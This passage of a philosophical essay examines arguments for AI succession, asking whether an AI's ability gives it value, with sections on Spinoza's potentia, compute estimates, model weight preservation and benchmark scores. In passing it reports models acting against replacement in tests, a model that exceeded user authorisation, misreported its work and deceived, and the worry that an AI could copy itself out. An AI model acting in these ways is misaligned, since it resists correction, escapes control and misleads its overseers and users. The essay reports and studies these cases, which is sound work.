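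Kulveit compares the potential of AI successors with humanity's own. In a list of brief arguments at the end of his essay, he writes that we are "very far from the limits of human potential". He argues that individual biological humans could be much smarter and wiser than they are, and that humanity as a whole is even further from its limits, so we should mostly work on reaching that potential first. He allows that some future version of humanity may want to hand over to AI, but he thinks a handover that a wise and competent humanity chose after reflection would be very different from a "handover to moloch". Moloch is a nickname for the sort of ruinous competition that none of the competitors wants.

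He gives no evidence that people could become much wiser, so the human potential he appeals to is as untested as AI's, and he doesn't show that it is as great. A brain has to fit inside a skull, while a computer can fill a building, and if the forecast of superintelligence is right, AI's upper limit is higher. His better point is that if people keep control for another century and improve themselves, they can still create successors afterwards, whereas if AI replaces us now, nobody will find out what we could have become. Kulveit also worries that replacement might irreversibly destroy things about human life that we value but don't yet understand. Sutton would reply with the first step of his argument, that nobody is in a position to arrange a century's wait. That may well be true, but it doesn't make immediate succession any better.

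Even so, comparing the potential of humans and machines creates a difficulty for people who resist successionism. In the invented example, the machine would match the person's 5 units by using only a twentieth of its ability. Its potential could therefore matter without being fully realised, though whether very able beings can be expected to use even a small part of their ability is an empirical question. Sutton himself described one way an AI could fail to reach its potential. If it sends out copies of itself to learn about the world and then takes in everything they bring back, the new material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and you could "lose your mind this way". He expects this kind of corruption to become a big concern.

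### How Sutton could reply

He could reply that he never ranked AI above humanity and mentioned our record only to loosen people's attachment to the way things are. On this view, any great change would be a bad bet if the present were excellent, but it is not, so we should be more open to one. This is a reasonable reply to complacency, but keeping humanity in charge would not mean keeping the present forever. The alternative to succession is the human future, and our record is only evidence of what that might be like. Still, nobody has even that much evidence about how a superintelligence would behave over centuries.

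He could also say that nobody can judge a newcomer by its record, since parents are right to welcome a newborn who has done nothing. But parents don't welcome a baby because they expect it to outperform them, and they would be just as glad of a child with ordinary gifts. They also don't have to disappear to make room for it. If we owe AI the kind of welcome parents give a child, its intelligence has little to do with why.

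Sutton's most interesting reply would be that the intelligence he has in mind is always in use. Elsewhere in the interview he describes an agent that receives a stream of sensations, actions and rewards throughout its life, and he says intelligence is about altering the actions to increase the rewards. He calls a system without goals "just a behaving system", and for this reason he denies that language models are intelligent at all. The kind of AI he hopes for would therefore always be learning and acting, so it would be hard to accuse him of admiring an unused ability.

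This brings his view of intelligence close to Aristotle's view of the good, since both centre on activity. They differ over what makes the activity good. Aristotle's musician has to play well, whereas Sutton's agent has to gain reward, whatever the reward is for. When Patel suggested giving AIs robust and "prosocial" values, which would lead them to act for the good of others, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that we could all agree on. Even if there are none, people can't celebrate their successors' achievements without some view of which ones are worth celebrating, and Sutton doesn't offer one.

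Sutton uses intelligence to explain who will have power. His reasons for welcoming the change are the growth of understanding, the arrival of design, a chosen sense of kinship, and dissatisfaction with the present. He should therefore not count as arguing from ability to value. At most, a listener who hears that the most intelligent beings will inherit the world, and that this is one of its great stages, may unknowingly assume that ability confers value.

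### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's case is entirely about the value of the successor. The notes to the *Benjamin Bratton* episode of his podcast, The Trajectory, say that its "Worthy Successor" series explores "the kinds of posthuman intelligences that deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Being able to seize that position is therefore not enough. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, a conversation with the journalist John Koetsier, he spoke of something that "flowers value into the galaxy", as life on Earth has done since it was "wiggling proteins".

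Faggella said firmly that such a successor would not come automatically, and that running the first thing that resembles strong AI on an enormous number of chips would be unlikely to produce one. Here he agrees with Kulveit, who accuses successionists of arguing that *some* succession might be desirable and then acting as if they had shown that the *likely* kinds are good. Faggella does not make that mistake, at least in this conversation.

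Faggella's caution also appears in the chart he uses to start discussions. One axis is the destination. People in the "preservation" camp want to create nothing beyond humanity, those in the "progression" camp want enhanced people with strong AI mainly as their tool, and those in the "ascension" camp hope that intelligence will rise as far above us as we have risen above our ancestors. The other axis is the means, which can be strict control, international collaboration or complete openness. Faggella places himself at ascension by collaboration, and thinks it may make sense to stay with progression for a while. He places the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio there too, as someone open to an eventual and much more gradual ascension. Sutton thinks it presumptuous to steer the distant future, but Faggella thinks a good future needs coordination and forethought, if only to prevent a reckless arms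 race.

Faggella values consciousness as well as capability. In New York he told his audience that the flame of consciousness, by which he meant the capacity for experience and moral value, may be the most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries the flame for now, but he thought other carriers might take it much further and fill the universe with kinds of bliss that we cannot feel. He told Koetsier that connecting brains to computers might be one way to ensure that a future AI was conscious to some degree. In this picture capability serves consciousness, because a more able carrier can spread experience more widely, provided it is conscious itself.

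But a being can have the capacity for experience without exercising it, as people do in dreamless sleep, and a successor could be conscious and spend its existence in misery or boredom. Faggella addresses this by including bliss, which exists only when it is felt, and this brings him closer to the argument from welfare. He told Koetsier that people define "worthy" differently. In September 2026 he published an interview in *The Trajectory* with the philosopher David Pearce, who thinks our overriding duty is to phase out suffering throughout the living world. A successor worthy by Pearce's standard might not need to be especially brilliant.

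Faggella disagrees sharply with his friend Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. By Faggella's account, Yampolskiy thinks that value beyond humanity does not count. Yampolskiy sees value continuing through his children and his own consciousness, and thinks a being whose experience went vastly beyond ours would not matter, because it was not human. Faggella has the stronger case. If a machine understood and enjoyed things more deeply than any person, its lack of human parents would be a strange reason to call its life worthless. But that only shows that an artificial being could have a valuable life. Someone could reject Yampolskiy's position and still think that the best future had both people and machines in it. *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats Faggella's idea as one version of a stronger view, on which a great future *must*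 differ radically from humanity today. It contrasts this with a "humanity forever" view, on which a great future stays recognisably human in its values.

Faggella also argues from comparisons with animals. He thinks we are right not to let goldfinches or woodlice set criminal law or plan the sewers, because society would otherwise be very hard to run. He doubts that human minds will have much to contribute among machines the size of planets that are a billion times faster and more creative than we are. This has some force as a point about who is competent to govern. Passengers, for example, leave the flying to the pilot. But the pilot's skill gives her authority only over the aircraft, and she has to use that authority to take the passengers where they are going. Similarly, a being's greater ability to run things does not show that its life is worth more than ours, or that it may run things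 without regard to us.

The best outcome Faggella hopes for is charity toward humans. The great intelligence might upload people into a "sugar cube" of computing hardware, where they would live through a trillion simulated years of bliss in perhaps six hours of Earth time. He imagines Shakespeare writing his best sonnet, falling in love, and eating ice cream, multiplied a thousandfold. This would last until the great intelligence decided to do "something actually productive with that compute". If bliss were all that mattered, the sugar cube would already be a productive use of the hardware. So he must think the intelligence would do something better with it, but he does not say what. If it would be better only because a greater mind was doing it, then Faggella has treated ability as if it were value.

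Koetsier's answer draws on Poul Anderson's novel *The Boat of a Million Years*, in which a few people who have never aged find that they no longer matter in a changed world and set off in a spaceship to explore. Koetsier would hope to do something similar. Perfectionism does not imply that the existence of more intelligent beings would make their exploring worthless, just as professionals' better understanding of Jupiter does not make an amateur astronomer's understanding worthless.

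### Potentia, and what Spinoza meant by it

Faggella calls what he thinks should spread through the galaxy "potentia". He told Koetsier that the idea came from Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, and referred listeners to an essay of his own. He seems to use the word to mean the whole range of powers that has grown from those early proteins, through "fish with legs", to us. He treats the growth of potentia as good in itself, and calls the "blooming of ascension" the great moral good. This is the closest he comes to inferring value from ability, and the claim's meaning depends on what counts as a power.

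Spinoza uses two Latin words, potentia and potestas, that English translates as "power". Critical Legal Thinking's *Power (potentia)* (2013) treats potentia as central to Spinoza's theories of natural right and political authority, and connects *capacity* with potestas. Faggella has written an essay, "Potentia and Potestas", on how to govern advanced AI.

On a common reading, potentia in Spinoza is always power in action. The third part of the *Ethics* (1677) says that each thing strives to persevere in its being. *Spinoza’s Metaphysics of Desire* argues that this striving should count as action, which for Spinoza means producing an effect that can be understood through the thing alone, and that he identifies a thing's striving with its causal powers. If so, a thing has no unused powers.

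Other passages in Spinoza support this reading. The last proposition in the first part of the *Ethics* is that everything that exists has some effect. In a letter of 1665 he says that a blind man is no more deprived of sight than a stone is, and that we think otherwise only because we compare him with other people or with his own past. Clara had the same gift for mathematics as Anna and never used it. On Spinoza's view, we imagine the theorems she might have proved because we compare her with Anna, and they were never a part of Clara that went to waste. By the same reasoning, a machine that could do remarkable things but did nothing would have no great potentia, however much we could imagine it doing.

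Faggella can find some support in Spinoza, who writes that the more capable a body is of doing many things at once, the more capable its mind is of perceiving many things at once. This sounds like praise of capability. Spinoza also treats an increase in a thing's power of acting as a passage to greater perfection. Someone who calls growth in potentia good is therefore not simply misusing the word.

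But Faggella's story doesn't fit the account of perfection in the preface to the fourth part of the *Ethics*. When Spinoza says that something becomes more perfect, he means that its power increases while it remains the kind of thing it is. A horse, he says, is destroyed as much by turning into a man as by turning into an insect. In Faggella's history of life, proteins give way to fish, fish to people and people to machines, and these changes are like the horse's. The new beings may have more power than the old ones, but on Spinoza's account nothing has become more perfect by being replaced. Spinoza also thinks that everything strives to persevere in its own being, which makes him an odd authority for the hope that humanity's "bowing out" will be delightful.

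Faggella is free to use Spinoza's word potentia in a different sense. If he means powers in use, then successors deserve our place only for what they experience and do, and their ability gives us no more than grounds for hope. The things he describes with most feeling, such as writing a sonnet or falling in love, fit this meaning. If he means the powers a being has available, then a gain in ability is good in itself, whether or not anyone uses it. In that case he does move from ability to value, without Spinoza's support.

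Some of his posts, which Kulveit quotes, lean towards the second meaning. Faggella has written of a kind of being "above man as man is above rodents", and has said that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth. Both remarks rank kinds of creature, and the second seems to hold our lack of intelligence against us directly. But they support the second meaning only in part, because he also requires consciousness and thinks that computing power alone won't produce a worthy successor. To tell which meaning he intends, we would need to know how he would judge a conscious machine that has immense ability but does almost nothing with it, and his conversation with Koetsier leaves that open.

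## Computing power and stored weights: ability that nobody is using

Faggella's "potentia" would be easier to judge if ability came in units. The ability of computer hardware can be measured in operations per second, where an operation is one small step such as multiplying two numbers. Writers on the far future use this measure to compare machines with brains, and their totals are so large that a reader may mistake them for amounts of value.

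### From operations to lives

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known comparisons of brains and computers in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998). The retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre reports edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so a computer would have to perform about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, instructions a second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate of a tenth of this, which was scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of size.

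In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough in the 2020s to do what people do. He was about right about the hardware. A top-end gaming graphics card now performs roughly 10¹⁴ simple operations a second, but nobody thinks this makes the card worth as much as a person.

Similar figures do support a moral argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimates how many lives are lost for each century we delay settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, and very advanced technology might get 10⁴² operations a second from each, or 10⁵⁵ in all. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so the hardware could simulate about 10³⁸ people at a time. Each century of delay therefore means about 10³⁸ fewer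 lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom treats 10¹⁷ as a high estimate, and Moravec's lower one would make the number of lives a thousand times greater. Bostrom also gives a version without simulated people, in which 10¹⁰ biological humans live around each star and every second of delay means more than 10¹³ fewer lives.

Computing power appears in Bostrom's argument only as a way of supporting people. If the same hardware ran at full speed with nobody living in it, his method would give a total of zero. He assumes that the lives would be worth living, and he says the argument also works for someone who values flourishing, noble character and aesthetic appreciation, so a perfectionist can accept it. His essay opens with suns that light and heat empty rooms, and he regrets that nobody is in them.

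Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom reckons that a delay of more than 10 million years would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by a single percentage point. He defines such a catastrophe as one that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently limits its potential. A successionist may point out that machines could be Earth-originating intelligent life too. But if they took our place, Bostrom's total would depend on whether they had worthwhile lives, which we could not learn from the number of operations they performed.

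It is hard to find anyone who thinks computing operations are valuable in themselves. Guillaume Verdon's faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence is close in spirit, but he speaks of intelligent systems, not arithmetic. Among philosophers, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, perhaps come closest. They describe a range of minds, from insects or even thermostats up to a superintelligence that computes more than the whole human population, with moral significance increasing along the range. But they are ranking minds, not operations, and they leave open how fast welfare grows with the cost of building a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than cost, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones would.

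Shulman and Bostrom also doubt that all of a brain's processing matters morally. Much of the cortex handles detailed visual images, yet a blind person can be just as aware as anyone else and has the same moral status. Moravec's estimate starts from visual processing, so while it may indicate fairly well what hardware a robot needs, it is a poor guide to how much awareness that hardware could support.

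### A cluster on four days

Suppose that a company owns a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that can perform 10²¹ operations a second. At 10¹⁷ operations a second per brain, this equals 10,000 human brains. (At Moravec's figure it equals 10 million, so anyone who wants to count in brains has to choose between estimates that differ a thousandfold.)

Suppose a computing cluster is idle on Monday. On Tuesday it computes hashes, as some cryptocurrencies require, by repeatedly running data through a function that returns a string of seemingly random digits until a string begins with enough zeros. On Wednesday it writes spam, tailoring a fraudulent message to each of several million people. On Thursday it searches for proofs of new theorems and finds some. The hardware is fully busy from Tuesday to Thursday and performs about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations each day.

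The cluster has the same abilities on all four days, so if ability were the good, Monday would be as good as Thursday. Counting the operations it actually performs is an improvement, because Monday then scores nothing, but Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday still score the same. Tuesday's work involves no thinking, and nearly all the strings are useless. Wednesday's work takes skill with language, and some perfectionists might give it a little credit for that, as people admire a forger's skill, but its purpose is to cheat people. Only Thursday's work might involve the knowledge or achievement that perfectionists prize. Even then, the machine might have neither, since it may understand nothing and the credit may belong to the people who built it.

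Suppose an engineer improves the software, so that the cluster proves the same theorems with a tenth of the operations and stands idle for the rest of the day. If operations were valuable in themselves, she would have destroyed nine-tenths of Thursday's value. Most people would say she had lost nothing and saved a lot of electricity. Someone who defends counting operations might answer that the company can use the spare hardware to prove ten times as many theorems, but they would then be counting theorems rather than operations.

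The owner of an idle computing cluster would still be sorry to lose it, because it could later be used to prove theorems. A farmer values a fallow field for the same reason. Hardware is valuable as a means, and how much good it does depends on what people run on it.

### Weights on a disk

A cluster has no cognitive ability without software, so a trained model that nobody is running is a better test of the argument from ability. Such a model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its owner can store them in a file. Companies replace their models every few months and have to decide what to do with the old files.

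In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives several reasons. In tests, some models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. Most speculatively, retirement might matter to the models themselves. Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it, but did not promise to act on them.

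None of these reasons depends on the file being good in itself. Anthropic says it wants to avoid permanently ruling anything out, so that it can make the models available again. It also distinguishes keeping a model from running it. Keeping the weights is a "small and low-cost first step", whereas the cost of offering models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number, which is why the company retires models.

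Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying customers can still talk to the model, and others can apply to use it through Anthropic's programming interface. Because the model's interview answers included a wish to go on sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. It did not promise the same for every model. Anthropic's staff and many users were fond of Opus 3 for its playfulness and philosophical monologues. Storing the weights would have been enough if they had cared only that the ability still existed, but the playfulness and monologues exist only when somebody runs the model.

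Copying is a problem for anyone who values ability as such. A company can copy a file of weights to a thousand disks for very little money. If each copy adds the value of another very able being, then the cheapest way to improve the universe is to store more copies. If extra copies add nothing, because the ability is the same in all of them, then one copy is enough, and the successionist has lost a reason to fill the galaxy with machines.

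The ability might instead belong to the model in the abstract. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on Anthropic's promise, considers the idea that a model is a mathematical object like the number 2, which nobody can preserve or destroy. On that view, the abilities of all possible models already exist, including models nobody has trained, so if ability were what mattered, there would be no reason to build any of them.

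OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a less clear example. In late September 2026, the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reported that the company had cancelled the model's October release after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported its work to them. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new model for the hardest projects.

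OpenAI ran the model in its tests and may still run it, so its ability has not been wholly unused, but the public never got to use it. If ability has value in itself, the cancellation lost nothing of value, because releasing the weights would not have changed them. If the value lies in use, the cancellation prevented whatever good work the model would have done, along with the harm. Jain's reasons were about how the model used its ability. Even "laziness", the industry's term for a model doing less of a job than it could, describes a running model that leaves some of its ability unused.

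Stored ability can also be dangerous. *Model weight preservation* quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström, who imagines a company discovering, after it releases a model, that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. He thinks it might be reckless to keep the weights, because someone could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. His fear, like the hope that a stored model might one day prove theorems, is about what would happen if someone ran the model.

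### Untrained, stored and running

Aristotle's distinction between aptitude, mastery and use seems at first to fit these systems. A network with random weights has aptitude, because training could teach it a great deal. After training, its stored weights have mastery, which is in use when the weights run on a chip.

Aristotle's example fits the stored weights worst. His grammarian can use his knowledge at will, and if he is asleep he will wake up. A file can't start anything, so somebody has to load it onto hardware and give it a task. In that respect it is more like a grammar book than a sleeping grammarian, although a reader has to study the book before she can parse a sentence with it, while a computer can run the weights straight away. The closest match to the sleeping grammarian may be a model already loaded into memory and ready to take a question.

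*Model weight preservation* compares stored weights with DNA. If scientists kept your DNA after your death and grew people from it who led splendid lives, none of them would be you, and their happiness would not make up for anything you had suffered. Unlike DNA, weights encode psychology, but the essay holds that this makes no difference, because you would not survive your death just because a stranger in a distant galaxy happened to share both your DNA and your psychology. Keeping a model's weights may therefore not keep alive any being that the model gave rise to, if there was one. The essay also holds that the mere existence of a copy need not give anyone friendship, achievement or any other item on a list of objective goods.

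Running a model isn't quite the same as using its mastery, either. A model that has learnt a lot of geometry might spend the day writing birthday messages, just as a grammarian can be awake without using his knowledge of grammar. It is also unclear who or what the knower would be. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, the essay distinguishes the model from each copy running on particular hardware, and from a thread, the series of copies that carry on a single conversation. One copy could be proving a theorem while another writes spam, so there would be no single answer to whether the model was using its knowledge well. The weights of today's models also stay the same however many questions they answer, whereas a person's capacities develop with use.

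Most of these difficulties count against the successionist. A file of stored weights is further from using knowledge than the sleeping mathematician is, and it may not be the kind of thing that can know anything.

### What we owe to sleepers

A better reason to think that idle capacities matter is that killing a woman in her sleep is as wrong as killing her when she is awake. She isn't reasoning, loving or choosing while she sleeps, so her capacity for these things seems to be what makes killing her wrong. Philosophers say that she has moral status, meaning that her interests count for their own sake. If idle capacities can give a being moral status, then a machine with greater capacities than ours might have higher status than we do, whatever it was doing.

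Some philosophers accept something like this. Shulman and Bostrom report that Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals* (2019), argues that the weight of an interest, such as avoiding a certain amount of suffering, should depend on the status of the being that has it. Status depends on the being's psychological attributes and potentials. So if a machine had five times a person's status, its headache would count five times as much as a person's equally bad headache. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a "super-patient". They note that some philosophers reject this possibility, on the grounds that humans already have full moral status and nothing can exceed it.

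But if Kagan is right and super-patients are possible, their status would determine how much their interests should count against ours once they exist, and it would not follow that we should make them. Similarly, a couple who have a baby come to owe it food, care and about two decades of attention. They may have had good reasons to want a child, but how much they would owe it was not one of them.

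Imagine a spaceship carrying 10,000 people in a dreamless sleep from which the crew could wake them. Switching off their life support would be a terrible wrong. But suppose the crew dies and the ship drifts on for a thousand years, keeping everyone alive and asleep, until it falls into a star. The passengers have full moral status the whole time, yet almost nothing good happens in their lives during those thousand years. If they were twice as intelligent, the loss would perhaps be greater, but the voyage would be no better. We think the crew should have woken them because waking life is worth having.

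A being with high status may be valuable simply by existing, so that a universe with the sleeping ship in it is better than one without it. The example doesn't rule out a small value of this kind, but it would be strange to want more of it. We respect the people who exist, but few of us think we ought to produce as many as possible, asleep or awake. If idle capacities were enough for status, every stored copy of a sufficiently able model might have it too, including the partly trained versions saved during training. Anthropic says it is uncertain about the moral status of its models, and it has taken some inexpensive precautions. That seems a sensible response to a possible obligation, and it doesn't commit the company to thinking that its archive holds great value.

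Shulman and Bostrom also describe "super-beneficiaries", beings superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They support the successionist's case better than super-patients do, because well-being is a good that somebody enjoys. Digital minds might run thousands of times faster than ours, cost far less to maintain, and feel pleasures that no human brain can. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that in the long run a world populated by such minds would contain much more well-being than life as we know it.

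But a super-beneficiary is defined by how efficiently it uses resources, and a very efficient being with no resources has no well-being. The paper's examples of perfectionist goods are also things that digital minds would do. It imagines "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing interest, and it says that a digital mind could flourish by exercising its characteristic capacities. Much of the case also depends on how many digital minds there could be. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the paper fails to distinguish a single being whose claims outweigh a person's from a crowd whose claims do so only collectively. The same cluster could in principle house 10,000 ordinary minds or a single enormous one, and these might have very different claims on us.

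Shulman and Bostrom separate whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to live with them. People who think it important to create good new lives would find creating them immensely attractive. But the philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that the strength of these beings' claims is a reason not to create them, since we might then have to give them everything we have. Others hold a "person-affecting" view, on which we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create new people, however happy they would be, so nobody would be wronged if the machines never existed. The strict form of this view also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject it for that reason. A milder version, which gives some extra weight to people who already exist, would still let us keep some of what we have.

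Once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian would have us give them all our resources and let humanity die out if we were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Both sides therefore have reason to agree to it in advance rather than risk ending up with nothing. The human share would be generous only if the total were as vast as Shulman and Bostrom expect. They also admit that making the arrangement last is the harder problem, because the humans it protects would be outnumbered by much faster and more capable minds.

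## Benchmark scores: what a test result shows about excellence

Nobody can tell how able a stored model is without running it, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmark scores are the main evidence for premise 1 of the argument from ability, the forecast that AI will exceed human beings in cognitive ability. They might seem to support premise 2 as well, because a model has to do something to get a score, and most perfectionists think the value lies in what a being does.

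### The record and the estimate

A benchmark score records how a system did on particular tasks at a particular time. It is also an estimate of how the system would do on similar tasks. A driving test works the same way. The examiner watches a learner drive for forty minutes and decides whether to trust her on the roads for decades. A pass records that she drove well during the test, but almost everyone values it as evidence of how she will drive later.

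Developers also test models mainly for the estimate. A company gives its model mathematics problems, whose answers are usually already known, to find out what the model could do with the problems that customers and researchers will bring to it later. Successionists who argue from ability rely on the estimate too, since having solved a particular set of test problems would be a poor reason for machines to inherit the Earth.

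If value lies in using an ability well, however, only the record describes anything valuable that has happened. The imagined machine could achieve 100 units of excellence but achieves 2. Its score on a good benchmark would reflect the 100, while its work on the benchmark would be part of the 2.

### A formula for intelligence

Formal measures of intelligence are built in the same way as the estimate. The best known comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, two computer scientists who later worked at Google DeepMind. They wanted a measure that would apply to any system at all, from a fly to a chatbot. They began with the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

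$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

An agent is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards.

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, whatever has happened so far.
- μ is a single environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
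- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ, averaged over all the ways their interaction might go.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit halves an environment's share, so a reward in an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as the same reward in one of 20 bits.

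The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards in every environment in E, giving more weight to simpler environments. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, since that program can learn something in almost any environment.

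There are infinitely many environments in E, and no agent could meet more than a tiny fraction of them. Nearly all of the sum therefore consists of rewards that the agent *would* collect in situations it will never be in. The total doesn't depend on how long the agent works, or even on whether it exists as a machine, because the formula applies to the rule. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, so if value went with Υ, the most valuable agent would be a mathematical object. Legg and Hutter don't claim this, since they were defining intelligence and not worth.

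One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how far they mean to measure ability and leave out actual outcomes. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks you "Yes or No?" You get the note if you answer "Yes" and lose it if you answer "No". After a few rounds, anyone sensible says "Yes" every time. In the thirteenth round, without warning, he shoots whoever says "Yes". A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and live. Legg and Hutter think "Yes" was still the intelligent choice, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed. That is a sensible way to measure ability, but it doesn't measure how well the two players' lives went, which also depends on the shooting.

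Legg and Hutter also say that they offer a definition, not a test. Nobody can compute K exactly, and a tester could try the agent in only a finite sample of environments and would have to estimate the rest. Legg and Hutter compare this with testing a sequence of digits for randomness. A sequence can pass every check statisticians run and still contain a pattern, and the remedy is to find better checks, not to redefine randomness as passing the existing ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on building a test from the formula and found that it is not straightforward.

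The formula gives simple environments more weight, which is controversial. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. Perfectionists have a further reason to be wary, because the formula weights environments by how briefly they can be described, which Legg and Hutter distinguish from how hard it is to do well in them. Perfectionists who prize achievement care about difficulty and about whether the goal was worth reaching, so they would want different weights even if they agreed to add up expected rewards.

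The everyday notion of a capability is hypothetical too. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, noticed that evaluators were measuring models' capabilities without having settled what it means for a model to be able to do something. Drawing on philosophical work on human abilities, they propose, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A model can meet this condition for years while stored on a disk, without succeeding at anything.

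Their analysis also explains why testing is hard. A failure counts against a capability only if the model was trying, and a model may fail because the instructions were unclear or the surrounding software kept losing its work. The tester has to create the conditions in which the model would show what it can do, and people can disagree about what those conditions are.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come with no instructions. Players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, human beginners had solved all 135 environments, while every leading AI model scored below 1%.

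The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation divides a human player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1% rather than 10%. The human player was the second-best of ten first-time players. The score for each level is capped at 100%, so an AI gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the human. Only actions that change the game count, so a model can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score.

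In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize scored at 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software around a model during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of dropping them.

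The choice of harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI had found something similar two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. In the official harness, Sol had lost its plans after every move, and it also lost access to earlier moves as the history grew. OpenAI had an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

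The two scores record that Astra played very well with its full memory and less well without it, as most people would. They conflict only if both are estimates of one quantity, how good Astra is at learning unfamiliar games. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, one would have to decide which conditions count as a fair chance to try, and ARC Prize declines to choose. It treats the Standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and the Provider Adapter as the way to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

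Others were less careful. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

Astra clearly did some things well. It devised a compact algebraic shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. In the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who had finished the level, and about half as many on average. The score reflects little of this, because it is capped at the human baseline and gives no credit for good notes.

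Some of the credit for a benchmark score may also belong to people who helped the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize described an extreme case in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for the purpose, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the credit for the 97.1% presumably belongs to the people who understood the game and wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but no strategy, so Astra has a much better claim to its 99.9%. If Astra understood the games at all, a perfectionist can give it roughly the credit that a clever person earns for an afternoon of puzzles. ARC Prize doesn't ask for more than that, and says that these closed games are far less complex than the real world and that it is not claiming Astra is artificial general intelligence.

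### Forty problems with known answers

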